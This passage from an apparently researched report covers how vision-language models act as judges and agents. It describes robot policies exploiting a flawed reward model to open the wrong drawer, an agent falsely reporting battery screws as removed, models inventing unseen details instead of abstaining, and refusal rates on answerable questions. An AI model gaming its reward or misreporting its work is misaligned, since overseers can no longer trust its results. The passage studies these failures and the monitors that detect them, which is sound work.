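| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is harder to explain by chance.

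The team also tested whether more accurate rewards produce better policies. Across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. The reward models were all the same model at different stages of training, so the result is less useful for choosing between different judges.

On the team's benchmark of 2,831 episodes, RoboReward 8B's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. GPT-5 mini helped create and check the labels, which may explain why it did better than the larger GPT-5 (0.811). RoboReward 8B had a clearer lead over GPT-5 mini on the 1,000 episodes that people had originally scored, with an average error of 0.768 against 0.862.

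### Rewarding the wrong drawer

A judge can be accurate on average and still make errors that training will amplify. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the reward model from *Robometer* (2026), which scores an attempt from eight video frames. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on RoboReward 8B's scores had much the same effect. Rewards based on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

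Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate rose, and before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures, the robot made little progress. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. After training, the share of attempts with a given outcome is proportional to

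old share × average of e^(r/β),

where *r* is the reward for an attempt and β is the strength of the penalty. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose every attempt received the average reward for its outcome and β were 0.5. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The shares measured after training were about 27% and 25%.

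So a failure can become more common without scoring higher than a success. If the penalty is strong, it only has to score above the average of the attempts it can replace. A developer can check for this by running the untrained policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. This check was right in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. In a task with coloured cubes, it correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead training to make stacking the wrong cube more common. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

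The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 attempts, compared with 24.2% for policies trained in simulation with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer than to those that opened the upper one. It seems to have recognised that a drawer had opened without using the instruction to check which one, so the mistake may have little to do with vision. *Robometer* had reported 18 correct acceptances and no false ones in its test of learning on a robot. With the same threshold for success, Luo and colleagues found that the model accepted 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 73% of successful ones. A model's accuracy on one task is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

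The team's remedy changes the images the judge sees. After each attempt, the software moves every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its starting position, renders the frames again and has Robometer score them. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if little happened. With these rewards, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1 points. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also did better on the real arm, opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

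### Training image generators on judges' scores

Image generators can also exploit flaws in a reward. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research on diffusion models, a common type of image generator, in which prolonged training against a reward model lowered performance on a separate measure. In the drawer task, by contrast, success rose along with the unwanted behaviour. The diffusion models' decline alone doesn't show that a VLM's visual errors were responsible.

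The known errors of image judges suggest how training on their scores could go wrong. GenEval's box test can penalise overlapping objects, so a generator trained on its scores could score higher by drawing objects unnaturally far apart. The VLM judges in Khan and colleagues' test often missed physical errors, so training on their scores might do little to correct misplaced shadows.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

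There seems to be no well-documented incident in which an investigation traced harm caused by a deployed VLM-based agent, robot or judge to a misread image. This doesn't show that such incidents are rare. An investigator would need the images the model received as well as the log of its actions, and would have to show that a correct reading would have prevented the harm. Kodandaram and colleagues recorded failures on people's own computers, but their categories mix visual errors with others.

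Even a controlled physical test can leave the cause of a false report of success unclear. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, an agent operated a gantry that dismantled electric-car batteries. In one setting, 11 of its 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which the agent had listed screws as removed when they were still in place. The agent may have misread the camera image or updated its list without checking the screws.

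## Do agents and robots know when they have not seen well enough to act?

An agent could avoid many of these failures by stopping before it acts on a doubtful reading. Whether it can do so depends on the kind of error. Suppose it has to check whether the box for "send me a paper copy" is ticked. If a pop-up covers the box or the screenshot is too blurred, the agent lacks information and can get more by closing the pop-up or zooming in. But the agent may also misread a ticked box in plain view as empty, report high confidence and give the same answer each time it looks. Nothing in its output then signals the error, and a second model occasionally makes the same one.

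### Four signals of uncertainty

The simplest signal is stated confidence, which a developer gets by asking the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the answer comes from the same model that may have misread the picture.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it produced. They take almost no extra work to collect, but they can be a misleading measure of confidence when the answer is a pair of coordinates. If a model assigns equal probability to 412 and 413 pixels, the last digit of its answer has a low probability, although either click would hit the button.

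A developer can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and measure how much the answers differ. This takes extra computation, and if the model misreads the image the same way each time, it will appear certain even though it is wrong.

The fourth signal comes from the model's internal activations. A small classifier can learn which activation patterns tend to accompany errors, but the developer needs access to those activations, which commercial providers generally don't give.

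Researchers often compare such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC is different from good calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gets 90% of its clicks right and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong clicks.

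### Questions that a video cannot answer

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, August 2026) tested whether 16 VLMs abstain, meaning that they decline to answer or act when the evidence is insufficient. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions about simulated physical scenes. In some pairs, the unanswerable version adds a wall that hides the outcome. In others, the video stops while dice are still tumbling or balls are still falling. In the rest, the video is complete but the question is faulty, for instance asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

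The models answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions (%), ordinary prompt | With instruction | Refuses answerable questions (%), ordinary prompt | With instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 78 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
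| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 34 | 63 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 83 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38 | 66 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29 | 74 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 | 64 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 57 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 12 | 66 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 76 | 2.8 | 25.6 |

With the ordinary prompt, every model answered more than half of the unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. In samples of these answers from six models, 87% to 99% described something that the video didn't show.

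The instruction raised abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, by a median factor of 2.6 across the 14 Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen models. GPT-5 Mini had the largest relative increase, about 11-fold, from only 3% to 34%.

With the instruction, the models also refused more answerable questions. The refusal rate on these questions was between 0.9% and 8.9% in those three families, 12.7% for LLaVA-Video-7B and 25.6% for Gemma. Even a small rise matters when most questions are answerable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, the instruction would prevent about 26 unfounded answers and add about 26 refusals of answerable questions. If 10 were unanswerable, it would prevent about 5 and add about 27. However, Gemini's accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 72%, so it would probably have got many of the refused ones wrong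 anyway.

The models were much worse at noticing missing visual evidence than at noticing a faulty question, a weakness that matters for agents and that these averages don't show. In the team's original evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of the questions with a false premise but on only 6.5% of the videos that ended too early.

Reasoning helped some models and hurt others. With the ordinary prompt, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention recall from 34% to 49%, but Qwen's reasoning version abstained less often than its non-reasoning version. This was despite doubts appearing in its reasoning for 24% of the unfounded answers that the team sampled. With the instruction, the reasoning version abstained more often than the non-reasoning one, so it could evidently decline to answer but often didn't unless prompted to.

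### Evidence that the model has but doesn't act on

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't detect that something is missing, or because it detects this and answers anyway. To tell these cases apart, Pramono and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They trained each classifier on one type of question and tested it on another.

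The best AUROC was 0.91, for a classifier trained on scenes with a wall and tested on complete videos with false-premise questions. The test videos had no wall, so the classifier can't simply have learned to detect one. The results were similar when the team used only unanswerable questions that the model had answered. This is good evidence that the model often represents that information is missing but answers anyway, much as other VLMs failed to use visual details they had encoded.

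However, 0.91 was the highest score in 12 such tests, and the lowest was 0.57. The team also used the test results to pick the best of 37 layers each time, so all the scores are somewhat higher than they would be in use.

In another experiment, the team took the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable questions at one layer and added it to the activations for answerable questions as the model responded. Across eight combinations of question types, this raised Qwen's refusals of answerable questions from 11% to 60% on average when the prompt included the instruction, and to 100% in one combination. With the ordinary prompt, the average rose only from 0% to 1%. The prompt seems to determine whether the signal leads Qwen to refuse, but it made little difference in LLaVA, where refusals rose to about 50% with either prompt.

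### Uncertainty about a click

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, June 2026) compares the four signals on GUI grounding. Its benchmark, ARGUS, tests 27 ways of scoring uncertainty on four open models and four sets of screenshots. Eight of these methods also work on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose internals the team couldn't access. The table gives the range of AUROC for each kind of method, using the best one for each pairing of model and dataset.

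| Signal | Open models | Commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.52–0.72 | 0.52–0.97 |
| Token probabilities | 0.66–0.87 | not available |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.51–0.82 | 0.51–0.78 |
| Internal activations | 0.76–0.89 | not available |

Methods based on internal activations were the most dependable and ranked first in 13 of the 16 pairings with open models. Methods based on stated confidence were the least predictable. On the commercial models, individual stated-confidence methods scored from 0.48 (no better than guessing) for Claude on OSWorld-G to 0.97 for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2.

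The 0.97 may be weak evidence that the signal detects visual errors. Gemini hit only 44.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, an easy test on which the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 88.3%. Many of Gemini's misses may have come from using the wrong coordinate scale, as on PointerBench, and a signal that detects scale errors doesn't necessarily detect a misread button.

A signal that works on one model may also fail on another. For a given open model, the methods ranked fairly similarly across datasets. But their ranking on Qwen2.5-VL-72B had almost no correlation with their rankings on the commercial models (0.08 on average).

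The choice of method also depends on which errors matter. A click that just misses a button may land on empty space, while one far from it may press something else. The best method for detecting misses was also the best for ranking them by size in only 2 of the 16 pairings.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how large a circle around the click has to be to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed radius was 833 to 1,547 pixels for the open models. A circle that large covers many controls, so it does not help choose between two neighbouring buttons.

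### Sampling clicks and setting a threshold

An uncertainty score becomes useful only with a rule for when to act. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, propose one that needs only the model's clicks:

1. The model answers the same instruction ten times, with randomness switched on. The software picks one of the ten clicks at random as the one it may carry out.
2. The software divides the screen into small squares, joins neighbouring squares with many clicks into regions, and calculates an uncertainty score from how the clicks are spread.
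3. On held-out screenshots with known targets, the software looks for the highest threshold at which the error rate among accepted clicks stays below the user's limit, with a margin for chance.
4. In use, the software carries out clicks that score at or below the threshold. It defers the others to a stronger model, in this study Gemini 3 Pro.

The uncertainty score is

U = 0.6(1 − Σ*pᵢ*²) + 0.2*H* + 0.2*A*,

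where *pᵢ* is the weight of region *i*, *H* is the entropy of these weights on a scale from 0 to 1, and *A* is close to 1 when the two leading regions are almost equal. If six clicks fall in one square and four in a distant one, U is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.62. If all ten fall in the same square, U is 0.02, whether or not it is the right square. The method therefore can't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time.

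On ScreenSpot-Pro, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across six open models, and it beat token probabilities on all four models that provided them. With deferral, Holo1.5-7B and Gemini together hit 58.7% of the targets, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. The combination can beat both models because each hits some targets that the other misses.

That result allowed up to 34% of the clicks accepted from Holo1.5-7B to be wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report the combined system's accuracy under any stricter limit. Another model, GTA1-7B, couldn't meet a limit of 42%. These limits don't cover deferred clicks. The paper opens with the example of a mistaken click at an online checkout, where a 34% error rate would be far too high.

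### How far the guarantee goes

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance and 700 held-out clicks pass it, of which 21 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample happened to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

21/700 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 700)) = 0.030 + 0.046 = 0.076.

The developer can therefore claim an error rate of at most about 7.6%, not 3%. SafeGround uses the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities and would give about 4.3% here.

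Both bounds assume that the developer didn't use the same clicks to choose the threshold. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a developer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes can have more than a 5% chance of relying on a bound that is too low. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this and raises the Hoeffding bound to about 9.5%. Alternatively, the developer can choose the threshold on half of the held-out clicks and calculate the bound on the other half.

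SafeGround's published procedure tries every score in the held-out set as a threshold without correcting for testing multiple thresholds. Its proof covers one fixed threshold, so it doesn't fully support the claim of 95% confidence. However, in the experiments, the average error rates over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the chosen limits.

Unfamiliar screens are a bigger problem, because the guarantee assumes that future clicks resemble the held-out ones. Suppose 3% of accepted clicks are wrong in familiar applications but 20% are wrong in a new one, where familiar icons have different meanings. If 30% of the agent's accepted clicks are in the new application, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.1%, above the 7.6% bound. Collecting more clicks from the familiar applications wouldn't fix this. Wang and colleagues took both their held-out and their test screenshots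 from ScreenSpot-Pro, so their experiments don't show how well the method works when the software changes.

One misread window can cause an agent to make several wrong clicks in a row, so 700 clicks from a few long runs are weaker evidence than 700 from unrelated screens.

### Robots that ask which bowl

In robotics, pairing requests for help with a statistical guarantee goes back to KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the table, the robot should ask which one. KnowNo aims to reach a success rate the user sets while asking for as little help as possible.

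The robot uses conformal prediction to decide whether to act or ask for help. Its planner treats the next step as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability. Using example tasks with known answers, the developer finds a cut-off that the correct option's probability meets, say, 90% of the time. If the cut-off is 0.2, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It acts if one option remains and asks if several remain. As long as new tasks resemble the examples, the correct option will be among those kept about 90% of the time.

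*LBAP* (2024), a later method that also considers whether an action is feasible, credits KnowNo mainly with defining the problem and calls its technique a basic baseline. KnowNo is also better suited to unclear instructions than to poor vision. If the robot mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the planner may find only one sensible option and not ask for help.

### Detecting failure from a policy's internal states

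A VLA outputs movements instead of choosing among written options, so a monitor needs another source of information. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's last-layer activations from successful and failed runs of several tasks. The network gives a failure score throughout each new run, and an alarm goes off if the score crosses a threshold that changes over time.

In simulation, two versions of SAFE averaged AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on tasks they hadn't trained on. Measures based on disagreement among ten sampled movements averaged 0.62 to 0.71, and those based on token probabilities averaged 0.54 to 0.62 on the two policies that output tokens. SAFE added less than 1% to the running time, while sampling ten movements took π0 about 1.5 times as long as sampling one, and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

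Conformal prediction sets the threshold here too, but it guarantees only a limit on false alarms. At a setting of 10%, at most about 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm. The detector could still miss any number of failures, since even one that never raised an alarm would meet the guarantee. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, points out that this limit can also fail on new tasks, because the developer calibrates the threshold on familiar ones.

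*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests SAFE under changes such as extra objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. It also introduces a version of SAFE, also called SAFECAST, that is trained and calibrated on runs with such changes. The table gives F1 scores for detecting failures, averaged over a wide range of thresholds.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
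| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings. But with π0 on the real robot, both scored below a rule that predicts failure every time. That rule does well because more than half of those runs failed, and it would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. Still, the result shows that a detector with a good AUROC in simulation can perform poorly on a real robot in changed conditions. (The paper's own AUROC figures can't be compared with SAFE's, because Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated them in a way that gives constant guessing a score of 0 instead of 0.5.)

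The improvement may not come only from training on changed scenes. For π0 in simulation, the original training data contained 16 failed runs, and the changed scenes added 15 more. Almost doubling the number of failures might have helped even if the scenes had not changed. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector may still do worse under changes it hasn't been trained on.

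### When is a pause worth its cost?

Even a good signal causes many needless pauses when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of an agent's clicks are wrong, and the agent pauses before 80% of the wrong clicks and 15% of the right ones, roughly what an AUROC of 0.9 allows. In 1,000 clicks, it would pause 40 times before wrong clicks and more than 140 times before right ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the action. If a pause would reveal the error, it pays off when

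P(wrong) × cost of the error > cost of the pause.

Suppose answering the agent's question takes the user 30 seconds. Opening the wrong menu wastes only a few seconds, so the agent should never ask before opening one. If a wrong order takes an hour to cancel, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 30/3,600, or about 0.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this, a developer would need about 360 held-out orders of the same kind without a mistake. Without such evidence, the agent should ask before every order, however confident it is.

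The same applies to other actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending a message, deleting files without a backup or accepting a contract. For a robot, they include pouring a liquid, cutting something and moving a heavy object near a person. If the system pauses only when it signals uncertainty, it will still act on confident misreadings. The agent should also state what it has read, for example "This order includes a paper copy for £3", because "May I continue?" gives the user nothing to check. Users who are asked too often may start approving without reading.

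When an action is easy to undo, it is usually better for an agent or robot to look again than to ask a question. An agent can zoom in or bring a covered window to the front, and a robot can move its camera. A false alarm then wastes a few seconds. A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far above the limit that RESCUE calculated for making a robot start again, but a detector with that rate could still be useful for deciding when a robot should look again before closing its gripper.
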